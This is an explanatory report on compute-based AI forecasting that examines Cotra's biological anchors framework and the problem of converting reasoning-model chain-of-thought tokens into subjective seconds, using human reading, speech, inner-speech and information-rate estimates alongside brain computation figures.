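# Converting reasoning-model chains of thought into brain-based subjective seconds

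## How compute-based forecasts came to count thinking in seconds

Compute-based forecasting tries to predict when powerful artificial intelligence will arrive by estimating how much computation it would take to build and when someone will be able to afford it. The best-known forecasts of this kind use the human brain as their yardstick. To compare a brain with a computer program, forecasters needed a shared unit of time, and they settled on the *subjective second*, which is roughly the time a model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second. The unit was fairly easy to apply to the language models of 2020, but the models of 2026 write long stretches of working before they answer, and forecasters have not agreed on how much of that working makes up one subjective second.

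### Some terms

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, short strings of characters that average about three quarters of an English word. The model is a neural network, a very large set of multiplications and additions whose results depend on adjustable numbers called *parameters*. A *forward pass* is one run of the network from input to output, and the model produces one token per pass when writing. A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. In a simple network, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per pass, so a model with a billion parameters uses about two billion FLOP per token.

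*Training* sets the model's parameters. The model makes a prediction or an attempt, and an algorithm scores it and shifts the parameters slightly in whatever direction would have scored better. *Inference* is running the finished model. A developer pays for training once and for inference every time somebody uses the model.

*Reinforcement learning* trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes the variety that AI companies now rely on most for coding, in which the model makes many attempts at problems that a computer can check, and training reinforces whatever led to success or partial progress. A *chain of thought* is the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning,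 to write long chains of thought. The research group Epoch AI dates the first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, to September 2024.

### The question Cotra asked

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a report on transformative AI (TAI), made the subjective second a standard unit. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know when the computation needed to train a "transformative model" would become affordable. Such a model, run in many copies, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

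Epoch AI's summary of the report gives two reasons for basing forecasts on computation rather than on data or ideas. First, researchers proposed many of the methods behind modern AI decades before those methods became competitive, and the main change in between was larger computers. Second, computation is easy to count, whereas data and algorithms have no standard unit.

A forecaster then has to estimate how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020, and when a developer could afford it. The second estimate is easier because forecasters can extend past trends in hardware prices, spending and the efficiency of algorithms. There was no such trend for the training requirement, since nobody had trained a transformative model. Cotra turned to the brain because it is the one working example of general intelligence, so the computation that went into producing it might indicate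 how much a machine would need.

Cotra gave six readings of "the computation that went into producing a brain", called the biological anchors. The lifetime anchor counts what one brain computes from birth to about age 32. The evolution anchor counts what all animal nervous systems have computed since the first neurons. The genome anchor combines the computation needed to run a brain with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The other three, the neural network anchors, assume a model that runs on about as much computation as a brain and is built like the networks of 2020. They differ in whether the model's training feedback covers short, medium or long stretches of subjective time. Cotra gave these three a total weight of 65% (20% short, 30% medium, 15% long). Genome and evolution get 10% each and lifetime 5%, and the last 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low.

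The lifetime and evolution anchors give a total number of FLOP directly, while the neural network anchors and the genome anchor use a formula that includes subjective seconds to calculate the total.

### The training formula

The intuition is simple enough. In the lay account by Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky (Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*), a model learns a task by trying it, or watching it, a great many times. A bigger model costs more to run for each moment of trying, and a longer task has more moments in it, so a million tries at an hour-long task cost far more than a million tries at a task that takes a second. Cotra put this as a product:

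Train FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the computation the model does in one subjective second. Cotra's central guess for a transformative model was about 1e16 FLOP (a 1 followed by 16 zeros), ten times her central estimate for the brain.
- H is the effective horizon length: how much data, in subjective seconds, the model must process before anyone can tell whether a small change to it helped or hurt.
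- P is the number of parameters. K and α are constants that describe how the need for data grows with the size of the model, and K × P^α is the number of separate horizons, or data points, that training requires. With α at 0.8, doubling the parameters raises that number by about 74%.

F is in FLOP per subjective second and H is in subjective seconds per data point, so the seconds cancel and leave FLOP, but only if F and H define a subjective second the same way.

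Cotra worked through a small case, a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person can. The aim here is a general skill at picking up games, which means that one data point is a whole session of learning a new one. People need several hours to get good at a new game, and she took one subjective hour as the horizon, so H is 3,600. For the size of the model she reasoned from animals. Mice can learn fairly complex new behaviours and the evidence for smaller animals is murkier, so she supposed a model somewhere between a bee and a mouse, with at least 3e9 parameters and an F of 1e11. K is 1,700 and α is 0.8. The steps run as follows:

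- 3e9 to the power 0.8 is about 3.8e7.
- Multiplying by 1,700 gives about 6.5e10 data points, each an hour long.
- Multiplying by 3,600 gives about 2.3e14 subjective seconds, or some seven million years of play.
- Multiplying by 1e11 gives about 2.3e25 FLOP.

This agrees with Cotra's answer of 2e25. Her printed line mistakenly raises 1e11 to a power where it should raise the parameter count, which would give about 4e26. Her result follows only from the 3e9 parameters she states just beforehand, which the calculation above uses.

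The training run would cost about $200 million at 1e17 FLOP per dollar, a price she thought optimistic for 2020. She was not surprised that nobody had spent that much on a model that learns video games.

Almost all of that cost comes from the horizon. If one second of play were enough to show whether a change had helped, and everything else stayed the same, the cost would fall by a factor of 3,600, to about $65,000. In *Beyond The Last Horizon*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, similarly argues that developers can give a model a billion next-word predictions to practise on, but a billion video games at ten hours each would take ten billion hours, even if that many games existed.

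H matters much more for a transformative model. Cotra's median training requirement was about 1e31 FLOP on the short-horizon anchor and about 1e38 on the long one, a ten-million-fold difference. She called H her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. According to Karnofsky, the technical reviewers found this part of the analysis, the attempt to estimate how much compute it takes to try a task, the most contentious.

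### How the forecast fared

Cotra's model combined the requirement with trends in affordability and gave a median date of 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. In the post that released the draft, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she described the quantitative estimates as "very much in flux". By 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040.

Most forecasters now think 2050 is far too late for transformative AI. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) revisited the report and put the current range of opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, meaning the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. This is a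 lower bar than transformative AI, but a 2028 date for it is hard to reconcile with a 2050 median for transformative AI. Cotra, who has also kept revising her forecasts, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that the software forecasts she had made that January already felt much too conservative.

Alexander thinks Cotra got the framework and most of the inputs roughly right but was badly wrong about algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. She relied mainly on a study of image classifiers by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that a 2019 model could match AlexNet, a landmark classifier from 2012, with about 44 times less training computation, which means the requirement halved every 16 months. Cotra suspected that progress towards a transformative model would be slower than progress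 on a narrow benchmark, so she assumed a halving every two to three years, or roughly 30% improvement a year. Alexander puts the actual improvement at 200% a year, a tripling.

He attributes the gap to researchers having already made the easy gains on image classification, while plenty remained at the frontier of AI. The tripling itself looks fairly solid. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of roughly threefold to fourfold a year, although Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes his as a guess.

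Forecasters call the combination of computation and algorithms effective compute. Alexander reports that Cotra's assumptions implied it would grow 3.6-fold a year, but that it actually grew 10.7-fold. Over five years that difference compounds to a factor of about 230. Tom Davidson's 2023 revision of Cotra's model, which accounts for AI speeding up AI research, had forecast 2043. Alexander also cites a recalculation by John Crox, who put the measured rates into Davidson's model and got 2030.

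If that is right, the horizon had little to do with the error. Alexander agrees, saying that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the forecast. Faster growth in effective compute also reduces the horizon's effect on dates. At 3.6-fold a year, effective compute takes between twelve and thirteen years to cover the seven orders of magnitude between Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon medians. At 10.7-fold a year it takes about seven, which is still a large difference when the whole forecast is for the next decade or two.

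F has also drawn criticism. Cotra allowed for machines being less efficient than brains, basing this allowance partly on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Alexander relays reader David Schneider-Joseph's objection that most of these comparisons had little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later. The objection seems fair.

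Commentators still disagree about how much reasoning models contributed to the forecast's failure. These models shift computation from training to inference, where it is called test-time compute, because writing a long chain of thought takes more work on every question. Alexander noticed that around 2024, when this shift began, there was a kink in the trend in the length of tasks AI can do. He judged the shift a minor cause of the failure, partly because it affected "a parameter Cotra wasn't measuring". A LessWrong reply, *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, treats it as a much more important cause. It argues that GPT-5 took at most about ten times the training computation of GPT-4, whereas earlier generations of OpenAI's models had each taken about a hundred times their predecessor's, so a good part of the recent progress must have come from something other than bigger training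 runs.

The timing of recent progress fits the critic's argument. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of ability, and the best score on it has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length. But reasoning models brought a new style of training as well as longer answers, and the index cannot separate the effects of the two. Either way, Alexander identified a real gap in Cotra's framework, which had no separate term for how long a model thinks before it answers.

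### Where reasoning models cause trouble

The nearest thing to such a term is an assumption about speed. To convert F into a parameter count, Cotra had to decide how many forward passes a model makes per second. She imagined a transformative model that works mainly in language, at one token per pass, and noted that it would need a few passes per second to match the pace at which people talk, read and type. She knew that developers can run a model much faster than this, but she assumed one running at "human speed" and allowed a range from 0.1 to 10 passes per second.

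It was reasonable to count the output of the models of the time at the speed of speech or typing, because their output was roughly the text a person would have spoken or typed. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, began its answer with its first token. Cotra's impression was that most tasks it could do would take a person less than a minute, and Karnofsky compared it to somebody who puts no more than a second of thought into each word.

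A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before the first word of its answer. Most of that text takes the place of thinking a person would do silently, and there is no particular reason to think that silent thought runs at the speed of speech. A chain of thought of 10,000 tokens amounts to about 56 minutes of thinking at three tokens per subjective second, but 100 seconds at 100 tokens per subjective second. The network does the same arithmetic in both cases, so inspecting the model or timing the hardware could not show which rate is right. Moving from the lower rate to the higher one makes F about 33 times larger, because each subjective second contains about 33 times as many forward passes. It also makes every stretch of the model's training about 33 times shorter when a forecaster measures it in subjective seconds to estimate H.

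## The subjective second, and how many tokens fit in one at the speed of language

The *conversion rate* is the number of tokens that count as one subjective second. The obvious way to estimate it is from how fast people read, talk and think in words, because the unit began as a comparison between a model and a reader. Estimates based on human language range from about one token per subjective second to nearly a hundred, mostly because of disagreement about what to count.

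### What the unit measures

A subjective second is the amount of data a person processes in one second. A model's count of subjective seconds doesn't show whether the model experiences anything, how long it runs by the clock, or how much arithmetic it does.

Cotra's example, which Epoch AI quotes in its summary, is a person reading non-technical text at three to four words a second. One subjective second for a language model is then the time it takes to read three or four words, or about four or five tokens. She also imagined a model that runs on 1,000 times as many FLOP/s as the brain but reads 3,000 to 4,000 words a second. This model fits 1,000 subjective seconds into each second on the clock, so it does about as much computation per subjective second as a person.

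A faster chip therefore shortens the clock time of a chain of thought but not its subjective time. Suppose a model writes a 10,000-token chain of thought and the conversion rate is five tokens per subjective second. The chain then lasts 2,000 subjective seconds, or about 33 minutes, whether the hardware produces 50 tokens a second and finishes in 200 seconds or produces 500 and finishes in 20. A model with ten times as many parameters would need roughly ten times the computation to write the same text, but the subjective time would be the same.

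Cotra's longest horizons depended on running models much faster than people. A single data point with a horizon of 1e8 subjective seconds would take about three years of clock time at human speed, but about 28 hours at 1,000 times that speed. She therefore expected training on such horizons to need thousands of passes per second.

The human half of the definition is harder to specify. Cotra's reader reads non-technical material, and people read difficult material much more slowly. A mathematician who spends an hour on a 400-word page of a proof reads about 0.15 tokens a second, roughly thirty times slower than Cotra's reader. Most of that hour goes into thinking, which a count of the words read leaves out. This omission matters a lot for a model whose output is mostly working, though it mattered little for a model like GPT-3, which wrote no working of its own before answering.

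### Cotra's human pace

Cotra's range of 0.1 to 10 forward passes per second came from several rough comparisons. English speakers manage about 2.5 words (3.3 tokens) a second in conversation, readers about 4 words (5.3 tokens), and good typists slightly more than 1 word (1.3 tokens). Human reaction times average about 250 milliseconds and are closer to 100 milliseconds in fighter pilots and competitive gamers. If each forward pass is one action, a model would need 4 to 10 passes a second to react that fast. The bottom of the range comes from synapses, the connections between neurons. Each synapse carries a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second, so a model whose parameters work like synapses would use each parameter about that often.

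The comparisons overlap well enough for Cotra's purpose, which was to estimate a parameter count to within an order of magnitude or so. But a reaction time is a delay and a talking speed is a rate of output, so one doesn't determine the other. *Ultra Instinct*, an essay by the roboticist Eric Jang, describes chatbots that take about half a second to begin a reply as "1-2hz intelligence", meaning one or two reactions a second. Such a chatbot may still write many tokens a second once it has started. Jang estimates that people decide where to look and where to move their hands and feet about ten times a second, which matches the top of Cotra's range but has little to do with how fast anyone thinks through a problem.

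Cotra's central estimates imply a somewhat faster pace than her range. She paired 1e16 FLOP per subjective second with about 3e14 parameters, or 33 FLOP per parameter per subjective second. A simple language model uses about 2 FLOP per parameter on each token, so it would have to process about 16 tokens per subjective second to use that much. The figures differ because Cotra allowed for other kinds of network that use up to 100 FLOP per parameter in a single pass. She also expected developers to limit the number of parameters, since models with fewer parameters need less training data. Anyone who applies her central numbers to an ordinary language model is therefore using a conversion rate about three times her reading speed.

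Reading speeds also give a sense of how much text goes into training. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens. An estimate of 3,000 years to read that much without a break assumes about 3.2 tokens a second, which is close to the speed of conversation. At the four words a second that Cotra gives for reading, it would take about 1,800 years. Either estimate shows that GPT-3 was trained on far more text than any person could read, but these two reasonable choices of human pace give results that differ by nearly a factor of two.

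### Thinking in words

Silent thought is harder to time than reading or talking. Forecasters have used a figure of 380 words a minute, or about 8.4 tokens a second, from an experiment on inner speech by Rodney Korba. People silently solved short verbal problems and then reported the words that had gone through their heads. The figure counts these words, which were clipped and elliptical, per minute of solving time. When the same thoughts were expanded into full statements, the count rose about elevenfold, to the equivalent of some 4,200 words a minute, or 93 tokens a second.

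So one experiment supports both 8 and 93 tokens per subjective second, depending on whether one counts the words people noticed or the words they would need to explain their thinking. Neither count is very reliable, because both depend on people's memory of something that lasted only moments, and a full explanation may include reasoning that a person worked out only while explaining. Forecasters have some reason to prefer the lower figure, because it is close to the speeds at which people can read and can follow sped-up speech. That agreement may be a coincidence, though, since people who are reading or listening are taking in someone else's finished sentences.

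*The ConDialInt Model* (Grandchamp, Rapin and colleagues, 2019) helps explain the gap with its account of inner speech. A speaker settles on a meaning, then finds the words and grammar for it, then plans the movements of the mouth. Inner speech can stop at different points in this process. If it stops near the end, the person hears an inner voice talking in sentences. If it stops early, it is *condensed*, with less grammar and fewer words, and one key word can carry the meaning of many. At the extreme, a thought may have no words at all. A person who notices that it is raining and thinks only "umbrella" has done much the same thinking as a person who silently recites a sentence about the weather and where the umbrella is, but in far fewer words.

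When people talk to themselves in full sentences, they go only slightly faster than they would aloud. Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel (2016), in *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions*, had 20 adults make up sentences silently and aloud and time themselves. Speaking aloud took a little longer, which the researchers put down to the time it takes to move the tongue and lips. They also acknowledged that self-timing needs checking against physical measurements. *Internal speech is faster than external speech* (2024) also reports that silent speech is faster, and treats the difference as evidence that speakers use feedback to control their timing.

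A study of pupil size also shows how fast people count silently and aloud. In *Dissociable pupil-linked arousal during overt and inner speech*, Kuwamizu, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) asked people in Japan to count for 45 seconds, sometimes aloud and sometimes in their heads, and used the number they reached to check that they were counting. With plain numbers, they reached 46.9 on average in silence and 45.2 aloud, a difference small enough to be chance. With short phrases ("one cat, two cats"), they reached 33.6 in silence and 29.7 aloud, about 13% faster in silence. Counting in steps of two, three or four, they reached about 100 either way. People who counted fast aloud also counted fast in silence. Counting on instruction is a narrow sort of inner speech, as the researchers say, but if inner speech were also 13% faster than ordinary conversation, the rate would rise from 2.5 words a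 second to only about 2.8, or 3.8 tokens a second.

Korba's 380 words a minute is about two and a half times the speed of conversation, so probably much of what those people reported was already condensed. David Gilmore's "thought-hour", another unit for comparing models with people, counts 10,000 tokens as an hour of thinking. That is 2.8 tokens a second, which is a third of Korba's rate and much closer to the pace of full sentences.

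It is not obvious which form of inner speech a chain of thought resembles. Most chains of thought are written in nearly full sentences, which suggests the slow rate of a person silently talking that way. But a person can take a step in reasoning without putting it into words. A model also does some reasoning inside each forward pass, but it has to spread a long calculation over many tokens, and it uses the written steps to reach the answer. If the text stands in for everything a person would do silently, it is better compared with the spelled-out version of a thought, and the rate is closer to 93 tokens per subjective second than to 3.

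### Ten bits a second

Words are an awkward measure of thoughts that may contain few of them, so an alternative is to measure their information in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates the information throughput of human behaviour at about 10 bits a second. In Twenty Questions, for example, twenty well-chosen questions can identify one thing among about a million, so a player who thinks of something within a few seconds has selected about 20 bits in that time, at a rate of at most 10 bits a second.

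Their main worked example is a typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, which at five characters a word is 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist gets through about 10 bits a second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, describes this quantity as how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person can remove each second. The choice of key counts because it changes the text, but unrelated muscle twitches and small differences in how hard the typist hits a key do not.

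At one bit per character, a token of three quarters of a word carries about 3.75 bits, so 10 bits a second is about 2.7 tokens a second. This adds no evidence about language, because the 10 bits figure was itself calculated from the typist's two words a second. *Ultra Instinct* gets one token a second by assuming a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, which carry exactly 10 bits each if all are equally likely. Real text is much more predictable than that, so 2.7 is the better conversion for English.

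Tasks without language are more informative because they do not start from a typing speed. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 4.3e19 arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. One record-holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, taking in about 12 bits a second. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in 18 bits a second, and another who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in 5. The rate is 10 bits a second for professional StarCraft players and about 7 for top Tetris players.

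The cubing record is decent evidence against the view that thought runs much faster than speech and movement. Elon Musk holds a version of this view, and Scientific American reports that he wants a direct link between brain and computer to get around the slowness of speaking and writing. If movement were the bottleneck in cubing, competitors would inspect the cube quickly and spend most of their time turning it, but they tend to split the time about equally between the two. The card record is also evidence against it, since the contestant's inspection time involved no performance and recall did not begin until five minutes after the deck appeared.

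The figure of 10 bits a second is only a round number. Zheng and Meister's table runs from about 5 bits a second to 50 for recognising objects, with reading at 28 to 45. It gives 13 for listening to English and 39 for speaking, averaged over 17 languages. Listeners generally keep up with speakers, so at least part of that threefold difference must come from how researchers estimate the predictability of language. At 3.75 bits per token, 5 to 50 bits a second is about 1.3 to 13 tokens a second, about the same range as the word counts give without Korba's highest figure.

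A bigger problem with using this measure for reasoning is that it counts only the information in the outcome. A chess player who thinks for twenty minutes and then picks one of about thirty legal moves has produced about five bits, or 0.004 bits a second. That is thousands of times lower than a typist's rate, but it doesn't mean the player thought thousands of times more slowly. Similarly, if a reasoning model writes 10,000 tokens and then answers with a single number, the measure counts only the number. The 10-bit figure is good evidence about how quickly people can take in and act on information, but much weaker evidence about how much intermediate work they do per second.

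The table shows how long a 10,000-token chain of thought would be at each rate, assuming three quarters of a word per token throughout.

| Human pace | Source | Words per second | Tokens per second | 10,000 tokens in subjective time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | Cotra | 1 | 1.3 | 2 hours 5 minutes |
| Ten bits a second | Zheng and Meister | 2 | 2.7 | 1 hour 3 minutes |
| Thought-hour | Gilmore | 2.1 | 2.8 | 1 hour |
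| Conversation | Cotra | 2.5 | 3.3 | 50 minutes |
| Reading | Cotra | 4 | 5.3 | 31 minutes |
| Inner speech, as reported | Korba | 6.3 | 8.4 | 20 minutes |
| Inner speech, spelled out | Korba | 70 | 93 | 1 minute 48 seconds |

Six of the seven rates lie within a factor of seven of one another. The outlier is the only one meant to count all the reasoning in a thought, so its disagreement with the rest is not enough reason to drop it.

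### Which data count

More precise measurements of people would narrow some of these ranges but would not settle the rate, because the definition depends on "data" without specifying which data.

A model's chain of thought is both output and input, because each token it writes feeds into every later forward pass. A person would need about two hours to type the 7,500 words in a 10,000-token chain of thought, about half an hour to read them, and a little over two and a half hours to do both. If each forward pass counted as rereading every earlier token, the total would be about 50 million tokens, or 108 days at Cotra's reading speed. That last figure is unreasonable, but the wording of the definition does not exclude it.

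Counting each token once seems the sensible convention. It fits Cotra's assumption that a language model reads or writes one token per forward pass, and it ties the unit to the text. Counting forward passes would work less well, because a model can read many tokens of a prompt in parallel. It might read 100,000 tokens of code in a few passes, while a person would need more than five hours at Cotra's reading speed, and longer to understand the code. The convention doesn't specify whether the person in the comparison is reading, typing or thinking.

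Thought without words makes this problem worse. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024), in *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, argue that inner speech varies from near constant in some adults to nonexistent in others. They compared 46 people who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot, and those who reported little did worse on a test of verbal memory and had more trouble judging rhymes. A commentary, *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, accepts these results as a contribution but says the conclusion that some people have no inner speech at all is unfounded. Either way, people with very little inner speech still plan their days and solve problems, and a conversion rate based on their inner words would be close to zero.

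If wordless thought is translated into text, the number of tokens depends on the translation. The speedcuber's 65 bits correspond to about 17 tokens of ordinary English, or 3.2 tokens per second of inspection. Naming the colour of each of the cube's 54 squares takes at least 54 tokens, or about 10 per second. The speedcuber did the same thing in both cases, and the rate tripled because the description was wordier. Chains of thought raise the same difficulty, since one model may write a paragraph to say what another says in a line.

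The gap is widest if "data" means everything that reaches the senses. A single light-sensitive cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits a second, and Zheng and Meister multiply this by six million cones to get about 1.6 billion bits a second for one eye. They estimate that the senses gather about 100 million times as much information as behaviour uses. At a billion bits a second, one subjective second would hold about 270 million tokens, and a 10,000-token chain of thought would last less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Cotra clearly did not intend this, because she counts only the three or four words her reader processes each second and leaves out the paper, the lighting and the room.

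There are decent reasons to leave the raw signal out. Much of it never gets beyond the early stages of vision, because the optic nerve carries at most about 100 million bits a second, a tenth or less of what the cones can send. People's visual resolution also falls off steeply a few degrees from where they are looking, even though they feel that they see the whole scene in sharp detail. Zheng and Meister also consider the suggestion that the brain stores a lot of this detail unconsciously. In one classic experiment, raising kittens in surroundings painted with vertical stripes changed their visual wiring. If the kittens learned perfectly that lines now fell within a 40-degree range instead of the full 180, they learned only about two bits. This shows how little information a simple statistical pattern contains, but not that a child learns equally little from watching people or handling objects.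 The sensory stream may therefore still matter to forecasters estimating how much data it takes to train a mind.

The definition works best when a person and a model handle the same material at an observable pace. If both read the same easy article, their pace can be compared by the amount of text read. If both play the same video game, as in Cotra's example from the previous section, a subjective second is a second of play at normal speed, and nobody has to decide how many words the screen is equivalent to. Silent reasoning has no such shared material. A forecaster can count the model's tokens, but human thought has no agreed units, so the forecaster has to supply them by assuming what the tokens replace.

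If a model's chain-of-thought tokens stand for the words that pass through a person's mind, roughly 3 to 8 tokens per subjective second is reasonable, and several independent measurements of speech and reading are close to that range. If the tokens stand for all of the person's reasoning, including the parts never put into words, the rate could be ten or more times higher. The second comparison is arguably more relevant to a reasoning model, but its rate is so far based on one small line of evidence about people solving short verbal puzzles.

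## How many tokens the brain's computing power would pay for

A forecaster can avoid the question of which words to count by comparing computation instead. Dividing an estimate of how much a brain computes in one second by how much a model computes per token gives the number of tokens the model could produce with the same amount of computation. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, that number is in the thousands.

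### What a brain computes in a second

The usual figure for the brain comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) by Joseph Carlsmith, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task the brain can do, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and warned that the science was very far from settled.

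His main method is to count the signals that pass between neurons. When a neuron fires, it sends an electrical pulse, called a spike, to its synapses, and each synapse then pushes the voltage of the next neuron up or down a little. The simplest version of the calculation runs as follows:

- The brain has about 100 billion neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 1e14 to 1e15 synapses in all.
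- A spike reaches the average synapse 0.1 to 1 times a second, which makes 1e13 to 1e15 spikes through synapses every second.
- Each spike adds a fixed amount to the next neuron's voltage. That is one addition, so one FLOP per spike gives 1e13 to 1e15 FLOP/s.

Older estimates used the same method but often assumed a firing rate of around 100 spikes a second. Carlsmith thinks this is much too high, mostly because of the energy it would take. He cites Peter Lennie's calculation that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Electrode recordings show faster firing, but they may be biased towards the most active cells.

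One FLOP per spike may be too little. The channels that a spike opens in the receiving neuron take time to close, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP per spike to model this. Two of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought a model could summarise the process with little compute or leave it out. If each spike needed 100 FLOP, the top of the range would rise to 1e17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s plausible, with a median of 1e15 for the kind of brain model he considered most closely. This report defines a *brain-second* as one second of computation at that median rate, or 1e15 FLOP.

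Complicated processes inside each neuron could add to the total. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Cotra said she doubted they would make up most of it because the brain has about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses. That would require more than a thousand times as much computation inside each neuron as at each synapse.

Other methods give some support to the central figure. *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* starts from a program that uses 2.6e12 FLOP to recognise an image, assumes ten images a second, and matches the program to a region of visual cortex with 280 million neurons. Scaling up to the brain's 86 billion neurons gives 8e15 FLOP/s. The true figure could be higher, because the visual cortex does much more than recognise still images. Physics also sets a ceiling, because erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. On one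 estimate, the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 2e22 erasures a second. Carlsmith gave a probability of less than 10% that the brain's abilities require more than 1e21 FLOP/s.

All of these figures are estimates. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

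Carlsmith was also estimating how much computing power would be enough, which may be more than the minimum needed. He compares the problem to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in an old one. The count shows how many bricks would be enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

### Why Cotra added a factor of ten

Cotra's figure of 1e16 FLOP per subjective second is ten times the figure for the brain. She divided the brain figure by ten because a transformative model would not have to do everything a brain does, then multiplied by about a hundred because human designs tend to be worse than evolved ones.

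Cotra's examples in the interview show how loose the second adjustment is. Eyes are smaller than cameras, see in finer detail and take fewer calories to make. Solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves but are much more expensive to manufacture, so the answer depends on what one compares. She also compared AI systems with animals. In *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander (2022) cites DeepMind's StarCraft player, which used about as much computation as a honeybee's brain and struck Cotra as about equally impressive. Alexander admitted he had no idea what this meant. On such evidence, a net factor of 1 or 100 would have been about as easy to defend as 10.

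### Tokens per brain-second

The computation per token is easier to estimate. The rule of about 2 FLOP per parameter applies only to *active* parameters, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 has 50 billion to 300 billion active parameters, which comes to 1e11 to 6e11 FLOP per token. The rule leaves out the computation used to attend to earlier text, so tokens late in a long chain of thought take somewhat more computation.

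Dividing a brain-second by these figures gives about 1,700 to 10,000 tokens. The table shows the same division for both ends of Carlsmith's range and for Cotra's transformative model.

| FLOP in one second | What it represents | Tokens at 6e11 FLOP each | Tokens at 1e11 FLOP each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | Low end for the brain | 17 | 100 |
| 1e15 | Central figure for the brain | 1,700 | 10,000 |
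| 1e16 | Cotra's transformative model | 17,000 | 100,000 |
| 1e17 | High end for the brain | 170,000 | 1,000,000 |

A larger model gets fewer tokens from the same compute. One with a trillion active parameters would use 2e12 FLOP per token and get 500 tokens from a brain-second. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, would have got about 2,900, so the mismatch with the speed of language predates reasoning models.

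At 3 to 8 tokens per subjective second, a GPT-5-class model does about 3e11 to 5e12 FLOP in that time. This is roughly 200 to 3,000 times less than the central figure for the brain, and 2,000 to 30,000 times less than Cotra's 1e16. Even at 93 tokens per subjective second, the rate for inner speech spelled out in full, the model does about 180 to 1,100 times less than 1e16.

Epoch AI ran into the same problem when it estimated how many human workers OpenAI's computers could replace. It estimated that OpenAI could run models with about 1e25 FLOP a day, enough for around 100,000 brains at 1e15 FLOP/s each. But it also estimated that GPT-5 processes 19 trillion tokens a day, while a person thinking at 380 words a minute processes about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. On that basis, the same computers could replace 80 million people, about 800 times as many. Epoch AI's preferred estimate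 of 7 million also accounts for how many tokens GPT-5 needs for software tasks. The article describes 7 million as about 500 times the brain-based count, though it is only 70 times 100,000.

Using 1,700 to 10,000 tokens per subjective second as a conversion rate assumes that a model does as much computation as a brain in each subjective second. But Cotra defines the unit by the amount of data processed, which allows a model to be much smaller than a brain. Her hypothetical video game learner, between a bee and a mouse in computing power, used 1e11 FLOP per subjective second. If tokens are converted at the speed of human language, GPT-5 would use only about 3 to 50 times as much.

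### Why the two rates disagree

Models may get more out of each operation than brains do. GPT-5 can do some software tasks that take a person an hour, such as debugging a program, though its computing power is not far above a mouse brain's. GPT-3 had already shown signs of this. Karnofsky compared it to a person talking without much thought, even though he estimated that the model was a bit smaller than a mouse brain.

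*How does bee learning compare with machine learning*, by Guille Costa, an intern at Open Philanthropy, makes a more direct comparison, between honeybees and a machine learning model at classifying images from a few examples. Taken at face value, the result suggested that a transformative model might need 1,000 times less computation than a brain. One commenter thought the comparison favoured the machine and reduced the figure to 20 times, which they called a "wild" guess. The discount seems right, because the model was built for that one kind of task, whereas a bee also uses its eyesight to judge distance and detect movement, and its brain has many other jobs.

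A human brain spends part of its 1e15 FLOP/s on seeing, balancing and moving, even while the person is working on a proof. If only a tenth of the total served the proof, the gap would shrink tenfold. Artificial networks would still have to be much more efficient than brains to explain the rest. Explaining the whole gap this way would require them to be hundreds or thousands of times better than evolved networks, whereas Cotra had assumed they were about a hundred times worse.

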